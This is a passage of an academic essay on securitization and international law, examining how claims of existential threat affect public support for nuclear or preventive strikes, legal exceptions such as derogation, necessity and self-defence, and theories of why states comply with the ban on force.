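Researchers have tested the public more closely than any other audience, because they can randomly assign people different versions of a story and compare their answers. The best-known experiments concern nuclear weapons. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to using them. Support rose dramatically when a nuclear weapon had a military advantage over conventional ones against an important target. Those who objected mostly feared setting a precedent for nuclear attacks on the United States or its allies.

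In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) then gave Americans a modern version of President Truman's choice in 1945. In July 2015, a representative sample read an invented news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to march on Tehran, where about 20,000 Americans would die, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city (Stanford News, 2017). Just over 59 percent supported the bomb, whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million (The National Interest, *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*).

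Another version of the story added a peace deal that would leave Iran's supreme leader as a spiritual figure without political power. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, reported that 41.1 percent were willing to accept it. Some of the support for the bomb probably came from people who disliked both original options, so a leader can influence public support by choosing which options people hear about.

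*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger set of experiments with the same Iranian scenario. In autumn 2024, 2,957 American adults answered one of fourteen versions online. Most versions gave the number of American soldiers who would die if the ground war continued, ranging from 100 to 40,000. The bomb would kill either 100,000 or 2 million civilians. People opposed to nuclear weapons were more willing to use them when projected American deaths were higher. Support was lower when the story mentioned political opposition to the war instead of any deaths. Support was also higher when the bomb would prevent all of 8,000 expected American deaths than when it would prevent 8,000 out of 20,000.

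These experiments are weaker evidence about securitization than the large numbers make them appear. In the Iranian scenario the United States will win the war either way, so its survival is never in doubt. Iran has also attacked first, so respondents did not have to excuse an attack that the UN Charter forbids. In the 2015 version Congress has already declared war, so they did not have to let a president bypass the legislature either. They were deciding whether to kill civilians to save soldiers, which falls under the separate body of law on how states may fight.

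Reminding people of that law can change their answers. *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (2019), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post by a researcher who had repeated the Iranian experiment with a co-author, reports that information about the Geneva Conventions reversed the result on saturation bombing. The researcher argues that support would be much lower in a real crisis, because generals and human rights groups would bring up the law. That may be too hopeful, since a government that wanted to bomb would have its own lawyers and generals to defend the bombing.

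Other experiments have tested "existential" fear as fear of one's own death rather than of the nation's end. In *Israel and the Nuclear Norm*, Horschig describes a study in which Israelis were more likely to support a nuclear strike on a foreign country after a reminder that they would die. She found similar support for nuclear use among Americans, whom she also surveyed for her dissertation (Horschig 2021). In *Incorporating Emotion into Securitisation Studies*, McGillen (2021) ran four experiments on securitizing moves and found, contrary to his expectations, that existential fear had no effect on whether people accepted the threat and the response. The moves that worked best frightened people and then reduced the fear, while those that left people frightened made them more defensive and less willing to agree. This is good evidence for the founders' view that a securitizing move needs a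 way out as well as a threat.

None of these experiments directly tested existential wording. To do so, a researcher would need to tell some people that their country might lose a war and others that it might cease to exist, while keeping the expected deaths and the proposed attack the same. The researcher would then ask both groups whether the government could break a particular rule.

A claim of self-defence also has to persuade people outside the country that makes it. NSC-68, an American strategy paper from 1950, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union but that proportionately more people abroad would doubt that it was just. Schwartz (2024) tested that idea in the United States and India by varying which country used the nuclear weapon. His scenarios included a terrorist group with a deeply buried atomic weapons laboratory and a war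 with Iran. He reported in Lawfare that between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use by foreign countries, and that people were no less supportive when an ally or partner used the weapon than when their own government did. But none of the targets had nuclear weapons, and people in a friendly country are easier to persuade than most of the world.

Polls about real strikes have a different weakness, because they are often taken after the decision. In December 2025, six months after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear facilities, a Reagan Institute survey found that 60 percent of Americans supported the strikes. FDD's *New Survey Reveals 60 Percent of Americans Approved of U.S. Strikes* (2025) puts support at 83 percent among Republicans and 39 percent among Democrats. A gap that wide suggests many people were judging the president as much as the danger. Majorities in both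 parties also supported sanctions, cyber operations and a renegotiated nuclear agreement, so approval of the bombing did not mean people saw no alternative.

Danger can also make people less willing to leave decisions to one leader. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* reports a survey, conducted during a bombing campaign against Iran, of Americans with military training. The share who thought the president alone should control the use of nuclear weapons fell by 10 percentage points as the campaign went on.

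*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents considered six military uses of AI, which differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. People who thought AI beneficial were much more supportive of these uses, but so were people who saw greater risks in it. The survey did not cover attacks on another country's AI programme, and someone frightened of AI might well want her own army to have it but still oppose bombing a rival's data centres.

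## Whether the rules are suspended, reinterpreted or used

When an audience accepts a securitizing move, it lets a government take extraordinary measures, which can depart from ordinary rules in at least four ways. The United States tried all of them after 11 September 2001. It acted outside the law when President George W. Bush secretly let the National Security Agency listen to some international calls without the court warrants that a 1978 statute required. It stretched a rule in August 2002, when government lawyers advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure. It used a legal exception when Bush declared a national emergency under a 1976 statute, three days after the attacks. It also slowly changed its routines. In 2004 border officers began fingerprinting most foreign visitors, and few visitors would now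 consider this an emergency measure.

These differences affect what can restrain a government. A judge can review whether the conditions for a legal exception were met, but only someone with enough power can stop an official who ignores the law altogether. The two cases can be hard to distinguish. George W. Bush's lawyers, for example, wrote a secret opinion arguing that the president's constitutional powers overrode the statute on wiretapping.

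### Schmitt's sovereign and the audience that can refuse

The best-known defence of acting outside the law comes from the German jurist Carl Schmitt, whose *Political Theology* (1922) opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." Schmitt argued that laws presuppose a normal situation. Their drafters cannot list every danger that might destroy the state or every step that might save it, so a constitution can at most specify who may act in an emergency. Someone must still decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it, and rules cannot settle either question. For Schmitt, whoever makes that decision holds supreme power, even if the constitution assigns it to someone else.

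Schmitt, who joined the Nazi Party in May 1933, had in mind Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution, which let the president suspend certain basic rights to restore public order. On 28 February 1933, the day after an arsonist burned the Reichstag, the parliament building, President Hindenburg used it at the request of Hitler's cabinet to suspend freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and protection from arbitrary arrest. The decree relied on an exception that the constitution provided, and parliament had the right to demand its repeal. But by the end of the year parliament was a one-party chamber and nobody was left who could say that the decree's conditions no longer held, so it stayed in force until 1945.

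Michael C. Williams argued in *Words, Images, Enemies* (2003) that the Copenhagen School's theory has the same structure as Schmitt's. In both, someone moves an issue out of ordinary politics by declaring a threat to survival, and the danger itself does not determine whether the issue belongs outside ordinary politics. But Schmitt's sovereign only has to decide, whereas a securitizing actor has to make a claim that an audience can question and reject. Williams thought this brought security policy back into public argument, where people could demand reasons for it. Critical Legal Thinking similarly describes securitization theory as an inverted and critical version of Schmitt's doctrine.

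How much the audience matters depends on who is in it. When secrecy limits it to a few ministers, securitization is hard to distinguish from a decision by Schmitt's sovereign. Schmitt's argument also concerns only a state's own legal order, so it does not imply that a sovereign can suspend the UN Charter.

### Changes that nobody announces

Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and other members of the Paris School doubt that security politics depends on such moments of decision. Bigo, whose account of immigration McDonald drew on, starts with the professionals who manage security, including police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts and the companies that sell them equipment. Following the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, he describes them as competing in a single field for budgets and for the authority to say what the dangers are. They tend to define new problems in terms of the tools they already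 have. Bigo also takes from the philosopher Michel Foucault the idea that modern governments control people more by sorting and monitoring them than by dramatic commands. On this view, security measures may never come before a parliament as a decision it could refuse.

The European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, Eurodac, fits this description. It opened in 2003 to help officials determine which country should handle a claim. Since 2015, police have also been able to search it, under certain conditions, to investigate terrorism and other serious crimes. Legislators approved both steps by the ordinary procedure, and nobody broke or suspended a rule, but police can now look for suspects among people who gave their fingerprints to ask for protection.

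The Paris School explains well how measures outlast the alarm that produced them, but it is much less useful for explaining how a war starts, because somebody has to order the first strike. Since it doesn't require a declaration or an acceptance, researchers who use it can struggle to say which issues have not become security matters.

Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit questioned the idea of ordinary politics in *Is Securitization Theory Racist?* (2020). They accused the Copenhagen School of "civilizationism", "methodological whiteness" and antiblack racism. In their reading, the School presents normal politics as reasoned, civilized dialogue, which it finds mainly in Europe, and securitization as a slide back toward a violent state of nature, which it finds especially in Africa. They argued that this leaves out both Europe's colonial violence and the racial violence that is part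 of normal politics in liberal states.

Critical Legal Thinking notes that members of the School vehemently contested the charges. Wæver and Buzan replied in the same journal that their critics had misrepresented the theory through a "deepfake methodology" of taking phrases out of context and splicing them together.

The School can reasonably defend its idea of normal politics, because "normal" can simply mean whatever rules are in force, good or bad. But whether or not the charge of racism is fair, this definition makes the theory of little use for studying ordinary rules that are themselves brutal. Until 1986 a South African police officer could arrest a Black man for being in a city without the right pass, even when no emergency had been declared. A researcher looking for extraordinary measures would find the states of emergency that the government declared in 1960 and 1985, but could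 easily overlook the pass laws.

### Stretching a rule from the inside

Governments that want to do something forbidden usually prefer to argue that the rule, properly read, allows it. For example, a government may stretch Article 51 of the UN Charter by calling a distant danger an imminent attack. Just Security's *Self-Preservation and the Erosion of International Law*, written during the 2026 debate over the attack on Iran, separates this tactic from the more radical self-preservation claim, that a state whose survival is at stake may override or ignore ordinary international law. A government that agrees with Dean Acheson, a former American Secretary of State, that the survival of states "is not a matter of law" is making this second claim and is no longer arguing about what Article 51 allows.

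Stretching a rule can do it less harm than ignoring it. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice considered states that break a rule but defend themselves by appealing to an exception within it. The court held that these states confirm the rule, whether or not the defence is sound, because they concede that they need a defence.

The danger is that a stretched reading can become the law if enough states accept it. Dill (2023), in *Threats to state survival as emergencies in international law*, cites Monica Hakimi's finding that military operations against Islamic State in Syria weakened the older view that only states can commit an armed attack. Many governments took part in those operations or tolerated them, and lawyers still dispute how far the law has changed. In this case, it is hard to distinguish stretching the law from changing it slowly through practice.

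Just Security argues that survival should explain the rules on force, not override them. States wrote those rules with their own survival in mind, so the rules should already let them protect themselves, and if they don't, states should develop the law together. The article concedes that the existing rules may not satisfy a state that believes it faces destruction. The gradual development of state practice would also offer little reassurance to a government that thinks it has a year left.

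### Exceptions with conditions attached

Britain imposed its Covid lockdown mostly under existing legal powers, although it looked like a textbook case of securitization. Critics, including the former Supreme Court judge Jonathan Sumption, argued that the 1984 public health law did not let ministers confine healthy people. The Court of Appeal ruled in December 2020 that it did. Britain also did not suspend any of its human rights treaties, since the relevant ones already allow restrictions on movement to protect public health.

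For worse emergencies, several human rights treaties let a state derogate, or temporarily suspend some of its obligations. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that binds most of the world's states, sets the conditions. A public emergency must threaten the life of the nation, and the government must officially proclaim it. The measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. They must respect the state's other international obligations and may not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. The government must also tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them when the suspension ends.

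Some rights stay in force even during an emergency. A state still may not kill people arbitrarily, torture them, enslave them or imprison them merely for being unable to fulfil a contract. It also may not convict them under retroactive criminal laws, deny them recognition as persons before the law, or take away their freedom of thought, conscience and religion.

This comes close to a rule for the exception, which Schmitt thought impossible. He would reply that somebody still has to decide whether the life of the nation is in danger. Judges have largely left that decision to governments. Just Security cites a 1978 case between Ireland and the United Kingdom in which the European Court of Human Rights held that national authorities are in principle better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists.

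Judges have been less deferential about the measures. After September 2001 Britain derogated so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the detentions, although eight of its nine judges accepted that there was an emergency. The judges were not persuaded that the situation strictly required the policy, because it applied only to foreigners and left free some British citizens who posed the same danger. Parliament replaced the detentions with restrictions called control orders.

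Derogation does not help a government that wants to bomb another country. It suspends duties toward people under the state's own jurisdiction, and Article 4 preserves the state's other obligations, including the ban on force.

A state can also plead necessity, which in principle applies to many kinds of obligation. Article 25 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out the conditions. Britain's response to a 1967 oil spill illustrates them. That March, the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. After other attempts to deal with the oil failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil.

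Britain offered no legal justification and no government protested, but the action seems to meet every condition. The coast was an essential interest. The peril was grave, and imminent because oil was already spilling. Bombing was the only way left to protect the coast. Since the ship was already wrecked, bombing it did no serious damage to an essential interest of Liberia, any other state or the international community. Britain had not contributed to the danger, and no obligation it might have broken ruled out the plea.

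Courts have applied these conditions strictly. In 1912 an arbitral tribunal accepted that a state might delay a payment that endangered its existence, but found it a clear exaggeration to claim that paying Russian claimants 6 million francs would have endangered the Ottoman Empire's. Hungary had a more serious case when it abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, citing dangers to the environment. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that customary law allows a plea of necessity but rejected Hungary's, partly because Hungary had other ways to deal with the problem. The Court also held that a state is not the sole judge of whether the conditions for necessity are met.

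The Court said in that judgment that a peril far in the future could count as imminent if it was already certain and inevitable. This might appeal to a government that fears a distant threat, since Webster's test for self-defence is much stricter. But a rival's weapons programme hardly ever makes an attack certain, and a state cannot plead necessity merely because it fears one.

Even certainty would not let a government use the plea to cover aggression. Article 26 of the same United Nations text rules out such pleas for breaches of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot agree to set it aside. The International Law Commission (2022), whose legal experts drafted the articles, put the prohibition of aggression first in a list of such norms. Article 25 would probably block the plea anyway, because an invasion seriously impairs the victim's essential interests. The drafters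 had a notorious example to guard against from August 1914, when the German chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law as German troops entered neutral Belgium. Lawyers still disagree about whether a use of force too minor to count as aggression could ever qualify.

Self-defence, by contrast, is an exception to the ban on force itself, so a state that defends itself lawfully has not broken the ban. According to a United Nations commentary, "lawful" here means that the state's actions must be necessary and proportionate, and must respect the rules of armed conflict that demand total restraint. States designed humanitarian law, which governs how they may fight, for emergencies, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) notes that they cannot plead necessity to depart from it unless it expressly says so.

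Other governments may also regard an attack as illegal and still treat the attacker leniently. The international lawyer Vidmar explains this with a distinction from J. L. Austin, the philosopher whose work on speech acts Wæver used. In 1956 Austin pointed out that a person can justify an act by denying that it was bad, or excuse it by admitting it was bad but denying full responsibility. Vidmar finds that governments and UN bodies have accepted excuses for illegal force. An excused attack leaves the ban on force intact, because lawyers cannot cite it as a precedent for a new right to attack.

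### The question that divided the Court

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for a legal opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the Court's answer, is the best authority governments have for the idea that a threat to survival might change what the law forbids.

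The judges held unanimously that nuclear force is unlawful if it violates Article 2(4) and fails to meet the requirements of Article 51, and that any use of nuclear weapons must also comply with humanitarian law. By eleven votes to three, they found that no rule banned the weapons as such in all circumstances. They then split seven to seven on a paragraph that passed only on the casting vote of the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui. In it, the Court found that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law, but that it could not "conclude definitively" whether this was so in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's very survival was at stake. Lawyers call such a failure to find an answer in the law a *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear".

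The seven judges who voted against the paragraph disagreed with one another as well as with the majority. Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma thought any use of nuclear weapons was illegal. Weeramantry wrote that a rule allowing the destruction of civilization might suit a suicide club but could not belong to a reasonable legal system. Koroma warned that the finding would let states that might use the weapons judge for themselves whether doing so was legal. Mohamed Shahabuddeen thought the Court could and should have given a definite answer.

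Stephen Schwebel, the American vice-president of the Court, thought nuclear threats could be lawful. He cited what Iraq took to be a nuclear threat during the 1991 Gulf War, which may have deterred it from using chemical and biological weapons. He was scathing about the finding, complaining that after months of studying the law "the Court discovers that there is none". Rosalyn Higgins called the *non liquet* unnecessary and wrong in law, and Shigeru Oda thought the Court should have declined to give an opinion at all. Gilbert Guillaume drew the most permissive conclusion, reasoning that if the law gives no guidance, states remain free to act as they think fit and may turn to nuclear weapons as the last means of ensuring their survival.

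Bedjaoui, whose casting vote had carried the paragraph, rejected that reading. He wrote that the Court had only recorded an uncertainty, and that it would be very rash to rank the survival of a state above the survival of humanity. In securitization theory's terms, the judges were arguing about which referent object came first. Carl-August Fleischhauer, who also voted for the paragraph, would have allowed a state whose existence was under attack to use nuclear weapons as a last resort, but only if the response was proportionate.

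This opinion gives very little support to a government that wants to attack first. The judges left open how far a state may go once it has a right to defend itself, but they agreed unanimously that nuclear force must always satisfy Article 51. The opinion is also advisory, so it is not binding.

In October 2025 the International Court of Justice considered a broader appeal to security. Israel had blocked all aid to Gaza from 2 March to 18 May that year, and had accused Hamas of infiltrating UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. In *Obligations of Israel in Relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025), the court held that protecting security interests is "not a free-standing exception" to humanitarian law. A state that wants to limit its duties for security reasons must point to a specific rule that lets it do so. Such rules allow an occupying state, for example, to inspect relief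 shipments and to temporarily restrict relief societies for urgent reasons of security. But it may never suspend all humanitarian activity in the territory.

Israel and the United States both rejected the opinion as political, according to The Morung Express' *World Court declares Israel 'obligated' to uphold human rights in Palestine*. The opinion also did not settle the question from 1996, since a government could still argue that survival is more than a security interest. But the government would have to explain which rule gives survival that effect, and the judges did not name one in 1996.

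### Where the law holds and where it retreats

Dill, a political scientist at Oxford, thinks the Court's hesitation in 1996 reflects a real ambiguity in the law. She explains the ambiguity by comparing two ways domestic law treats emergencies.

In what Dill calls a subject emergency, such as an attack on a woman in the street, the law lets the victim defend herself within limits that a court can enforce afterwards. She may not kill fifty bystanders, even if nothing else would save her, so the law may sometimes require her to accept her own death. In a community emergency, an armed threat endangers the lives of many people and the cultural, political and legal character of their community. Domestic law then tends to let the government decide what is necessary, because the legal system would not survive the destruction of the community. This is legitimate only if it helps restore the rule of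 law. Dill treats both as ideal types, since real emergency laws usually suspend some rules and keep others.

International law treats a state under attack like the woman in the street in two respects, as might be expected of law that would survive the end of any one state. First, a state may use force in self-defence only if an armed attack occurs, and international judges have ruled on whether one did. Second, it must obey humanitarian law however desperate its position, so it may not attack civilians even if it has no other way to defend itself.

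But Dill finds that the law leaves three questions to the attacked state. The first is what the war should aim to achieve. Many lawyers say that self-defence should only "halt and repel" an attack, but they disagree about what that involves, and states often fight for a settlement that leaves them safer than before. The second is whether the defensive war as a whole is proportionate. International judges affirm that it must be, but they have not said what this would forbid in a particular case and have sometimes treated proportionate force as whatever force is necessary. The third is when to stop. Article 51 gives the Security Council a role in ending the right of self-defence, but in practice the war goes on until the attacked state considers itself safe or loses.

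States, judges and scholars have made these retreats by interpreting the law, without formally suspending any of it. Dill attributes the retreats to the lack of a reliable enforcer. Lawyers want states to comply, and they expect a state to defy any rule that would make it stop halfway through a war for its survival. The limits that hold are easier to insist on because nobody can predict that obeying them will destroy a state. This explanation is plausible, although some of the deference may reflect sympathy for the victim of an attack, or how little judges know about a war while it is going on.

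Dill accepts the retreats on aims and on the end of the war because, if nobody will rescue the victim, letting both sides fight it out may be the surest way to bring them back under the law. She rejects the retreat on proportionality because a war without that limit can spread to other countries and, in the worst case, become a nuclear war that destroys the international community. International law depends on that community as domestic law depends on the state, so a retreat meant to restore the law could destroy it. She wants lawyers to weigh the state's war aims against the harm to everyone else, including countries outside the war. On that test, even survival would not justify a nuclear strike, because the strike would probably escalate the war.

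This asks a desperate state to accept a limit that, by Dill's own account, it has strong reasons to defy. Dill replies that nobody will obey a limit that lawyers have never asserted, and that the limits that now hold also began with lawyers asserting them. She may be right over several decades, but such a rule would offer little protection in the next crisis.

Dill also thinks that the requirement of an armed attack will rarely stop a state from saving itself, because an armed threat large enough to destroy a country would almost certainly count as an armed attack. But a government that fears a weapon still in development may believe that the danger is existential before any armed attack has occurred. Because the law is strictest before the war and most permissive once the government is defending itself, the government has a strong incentive to describe the rival's programme as part of an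 attack that has already begun.

If other states accept that description, the government gains wide freedom of action without anyone agreeing to set a rule aside. "Suspension" is the wrong word for this and for the British lockdown. The Copenhagen School's test, whether an audience will tolerate the violation of rules, can also miss such cases, because people who accept the government's legal argument don't think it has violated anything. A researcher has to find out which rule the government relied on and who could reject its reading. Bush's wiretapping comes much closer to suspension, because he bypassed the court whose permission the statute required and kept the programme secret from the public.

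## How an existential threat claim acts on the reasons states have to comply

Realists, who think that power explains most of what states do, don't expect law to restrain a government that fears for its country. Dill quotes the realist John Mearsheimer, who wrote that a state in trouble "can't dial 911" because nobody will come to its rescue. On this view, governments break agreements about their security when it suits them, and certainly when their survival is at stake. If so, it is somewhat puzzling that 193 states have ratified the UN Charter, which restricts their right to defend themselves.

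Realists also overlook how many different reasons a government can have for obeying a rule. It might leave a rival's laboratory alone because it fears sanctions, because it thinks the ban on force is right, or because its air force won't attack without a legal opinion. If it then convinces itself and its public that the country won't survive unless it destroys the laboratory, it may stop caring about sanctions while the air force still requires a legal opinion.

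### The price of breaking the rule

Andrew Guzman, an American law professor, tried in *How International Law Works* (2008) to explain why states comply with international law without assuming that any government cares about it. The states in his theory are selfish and calculating, and their preferences never change. They comply because breaking the law can hurt them in three ways. Other states may stop keeping their side of the bargain (reciprocity), go out of their way to punish the offender (retaliation), or decide that they can't trust it (reputation). Damage to reputation works more slowly, by leaving the offender with fewer partners or worse terms in later deals. Thompson, a political scientist who discussed the book in 2009, saw it as an attempt to combine optimism about compliance with the assumption that states are out for themselves.

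The theory explains compliance mainly by reputation. Reputation restrains a government only if its country will survive to need partners, and only if those partners can learn from a breach how the government will behave next time. An existential threat would remove the first condition only if destruction were nearly certain. A government that gives its country a 10 percent chance of being destroyed still has a 90 percent chance of needing its reputation.

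The claim has a larger effect on what other states learn. If they accept that the government faced a mortal danger unlike any other, they learn little from its attack about whether it will honour a fishing treaty next year. If they don't accept this, they learn that it will call a danger mortal when that is convenient, and they may trust it less than if it had offered no excuse at all. Guzman expected reputation to have little effect in such cases anyway. In a 2002 article, he argued that international law matters most where the stakes are modest, and least in matters such as war and military alliances.

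*Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), an Opinio Juris comment on his book, points out that he also found reciprocity and retaliation weak in treaties with many members. The ban on force is in such a treaty, and if one country bombs another, a third can't usefully respond by breaking the ban too. States that want to punish the attacker also face what Thompson calls the sanctioners' dilemma, in which they would gain as a group from enforcing the rule but each would rather leave enforcement to the others. If the attacker plausibly claims that its survival was at stake, the dilemma gets worse, because every reluctant government then has a respectable reason to do nothing. Reciprocity works better between two rivals with their own bargain. If one bombs the other's laboratory, the other can expel the inspectors it had agreed to admit.

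The victim of an attack needs no persuading to retaliate. A large enough strike is an armed attack, so Article 51 of the UN Charter lets the victim respond with force. Its leaders can also tell their own people that survival is at stake, with better evidence than the attacker had. If the victim can hit back, the prospect of retaliation is the reason to comply that a survival claim is least likely to weaken. However, fear of a neighbour's missiles would restrain a government even without the Charter.

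Guzman's three costs of breaking a rule don't include the precedent a breach sets, which may matter more for the law on force. *Precedent, Compliance, and Change in Customary International Law* argues that breaches of customary rules are hard to punish in the usual ways, but that a state may comply to avoid setting a precedent that undermines a rule it values. For example, a country with nuclear plants has reason to worry if other states accept "it might become a weapon" as a ground for bombing one. The more governments accept an attacker's survival claim, the less the attack harms its reputation, but the easier it becomes for a rival to use the same argument. *Self-Defence as a Justification for War* observes that powerful non-liberal states have echoed liberal democracies' elastic readings of the law. Its main example of a state other than the United States stretching self-defence is Russia,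 in Georgia and Ukraine.

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, add a form of punishment that requires neither a police force nor violence. Outcasting means denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. Medieval Iceland enforced its law this way, and so do the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. They trade certain chemicals only with one another, so a member that breaks the limits can lose that trade. The closest equivalent for an illegal war is economic sanctions authorized by the Security Council.

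Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting fails when there is little cooperation to withdraw. Their example in 2011 was Burma, which was already so isolated that other countries had almost nothing left to deny it. Outcasting also favours powerful states. After Antigua won a trade dispute with the United States over internet gambling, an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth up to $21 million a year. Antigua, which bought 58.2 percent of its imports from the United States in 2007, had not used this right when Hathaway and Shapiro wrote. They consider outcasting's nonviolence its most serious limit, because an offender willing to bear the exclusion can continue the offence.

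A government that believes its country is about to be destroyed will probably be willing to bear exclusion by other states. It may also face less exclusion, because outcasting works better when more states take part, and each government that accepts the survival claim and keeps trading weakens the sanctions. Hathaway and Shapiro favour having a court or similar body rule before states exclude anyone, partly because the delay gives states time to calm down and keeps the cooperative system from breaking down. But an attacker could finish a single night of bombing long before such a body ruled. The threat of exclusion has the most force when it covers something the attacker needs to survive, such as spare parts for its aircraft, an ally's intelligence or credit in the middle of a war.

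### When a higher stake favours restraint

It may seem obvious that the more a country has at stake, the easier any given cost is to bear. A simple inequality shows that this is only half true. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and neither Guzman nor Hathaway and Shapiro use it. Breaking the rule pays only if

(q − r)V > C

Here q is the chance that the country will be destroyed if its government obeys the rule, and r is the chance if it strikes. V is the value the government places on survival, and C is the total penalty for the violation, including sanctions and lost trust. The government's expected loss is qV if it obeys and rV + C if it strikes, so striking is the better choice only when rV + C is less than qV.

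Suppose C is 5. If V is 100, the strike must cut the danger by more than 5 percentage points, for example from 10 percent to 4. Now suppose the government comes to see the laboratory as a threat to the nation's existence rather than just its influence, so that V rises to 10,000. The strike then has to cut the danger by more than 0.05 percentage points, which is far less than any intelligence agency could measure.

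But a strike can also increase the danger. The rival might retaliate with weapons it already has, or it might have a second laboratory and start working there in earnest. In that case r is larger than q, and a higher V makes the strike worse. With C still at 5, the net benefit of striking would be:

| Value placed on survival (V) | Strike cuts the danger from 10 to 8 percent | Strike raises the danger from 10 to 12 percent |
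|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | −7 |
| 10,000 | +195 | −205 |

Framing the threat as existential makes the difference between r and q matter more, whichever is larger. A government that thinks its nation's life is at stake should fear a strike that backfires far more than a government quarreling over fishing grounds would. Leaders who call for a strike seldom discuss that risk. In a securitizing move, they describe the danger of waiting at length and then offer the strike as the way out, which assumes that striking is less dangerous than waiting (r is smaller than q).

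When V is small, the costs of breaking the law also protect a government against its own mistakes. Suppose its analysts expect a strike to cut the danger by 2 points, but it would really raise the danger by 2. If V is 100, the government doesn't strike, because the expected gain of 2 is less than the legal cost of 5. If V is 10,000, the expected gain is 200, so the government strikes and suffers a true net loss of 205. The legal cost is the same, but it no longer affects the decision, which depends almost entirely on a guess about whether the strike will help. If a leader treats survival as infinitely valuable, no finite cost can affect the decision, and it depends only on that guess.

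An accepted survival claim also lowers C, since allies who believe it will not impose sanctions. Suppose C falls from 5 to 2. When V is 100, the strike then has to cut the danger by only 2 percentage points instead of 5. When V is 10,000, the threshold falls from 0.05 points to 0.02, which hardly matters because it was already low. Winning over foreign governments therefore matters most when the attacker is not truly desperate.

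Two mistakes in the calculation favour the strike. A government may compare striking with doing nothing, although q should be the danger under the best lawful alternative. If inspections and deterrence would cut the danger from 10 percent to 7, and a strike would cut it to 8, the strike is the wrong choice at any value of V. A government may also count some effects of a breach as ordinary losses when they belong in r. If the breach drives away an ally that would have helped to defend the country, or sets a precedent that a stronger neighbour can use against it, the country is more likely to be destroyed later. This harm grows with V, so a government that puts survival first has more reason to worry about it than one that is only protecting its trade.

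Guzman's theory does not explain how a speech could raise V, because he treats preferences as fixed. A speech can still change beliefs about q and r, and it can persuade people that something they used to regard as a loss of rank amounts to national death.

### Reasons that need time and argument

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), rejected the idea that states obey treaties mainly for fear of punishment. They thought most breaches are not deliberate. The wording may be ambiguous, the state may lack the money or staff to do what it promised, or the promised change may take years. Their remedy is management, which includes reporting, technical help and extensive discussion. This suits a ministry with two officials that misses a deadline for reporting its emissions. It is of little use against a government that has decided to bomb a laboratory, because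 it assumes that the state wants to comply. But routine inspections can still matter, because inspectors who have been inside the laboratory may be able to show that it does not threaten the state's survival before anyone acts on the claim that it does.

Thomas Franck, who had pronounced Article 2(4) dead in 1970, later asked why states obey so many rules that nobody enforces. In *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990), he argued that a rule pulls states toward compliance when they believe it came into being and operates through the right process. He named four sources of this belief. Determinacy is how clear the rule is. Symbolic validation comes from the ceremonies and signs of authority that surround the rule. Coherence means treating like cases alike. Adherence is the rule's connection to the higher rules about how states make, interpret and apply law.

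Franck's theory does not explain compliance by what a state gains or loses, so in principle a larger V should not change the pull toward compliance. But a securitizing actor also claims to be in the right, telling its audience that the nation's right to live outranks any procedure. A parliament that accepts this may still think the Charter legitimate but temporarily give that legitimacy less weight.

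A survival claim may make a rule less determinate, both during a crisis and after it, even though a speech can't make the words "if an armed attack occurs" any less plain. Franck saw that very simple rules, which he called idiot rules, are easy to apply but sometimes give absurd results. Rules with more exceptions, which he called sophist rules, give more sensible results but need an interpreter whom everyone trusts. A survival claim makes the plain reading of Article 51 look absurd, which puts pressure on states to read in an exception. But they have no trusted interpreter to decide how far the exception goes, and *Self-Defence as a Justification for War* notes that they have never negotiated a definition of "armed attack".

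In an emergency, the symbols of international law compete with strong national ones. A Security Council meeting has its horseshoe table and formal show of hands, but a president speaking in front of the national flag has more effect on a domestic audience. An existential threat claim weakens adherence more directly. A government that says there is no time to consult the Council, or that a veto would make consultation pointless, cuts its connection to the body that should review its claim. It keeps part of that connection if it still sends the Council the required letter and argues that Article 51 covers what it did, but it gives up that part too if it makes the self-preservation claim.

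Coherence is the reason to comply that an existential threat claim weakens least, because it depends on other states. Any country can say it must survive, so a government that wants an exception has to explain why its rival, which now fears an attack, may not strike first for the same reason. It can avoid this question at home, where nobody speaks for the rival, but not at the United Nations.

Franck's theory is hard to test. Robert Keohane, a political scientist, objected in 1997 that it is difficult to measure a rule's legitimacy separately from the compliance that legitimacy is supposed to explain. Franck's supporters can say that the rule's pull was strong if a state obeys the ban on force in a crisis, or weak if it uses force. To avoid this, they would have to rate the rule on all four sources of legitimacy before the crisis began.

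### Lawyers in the room

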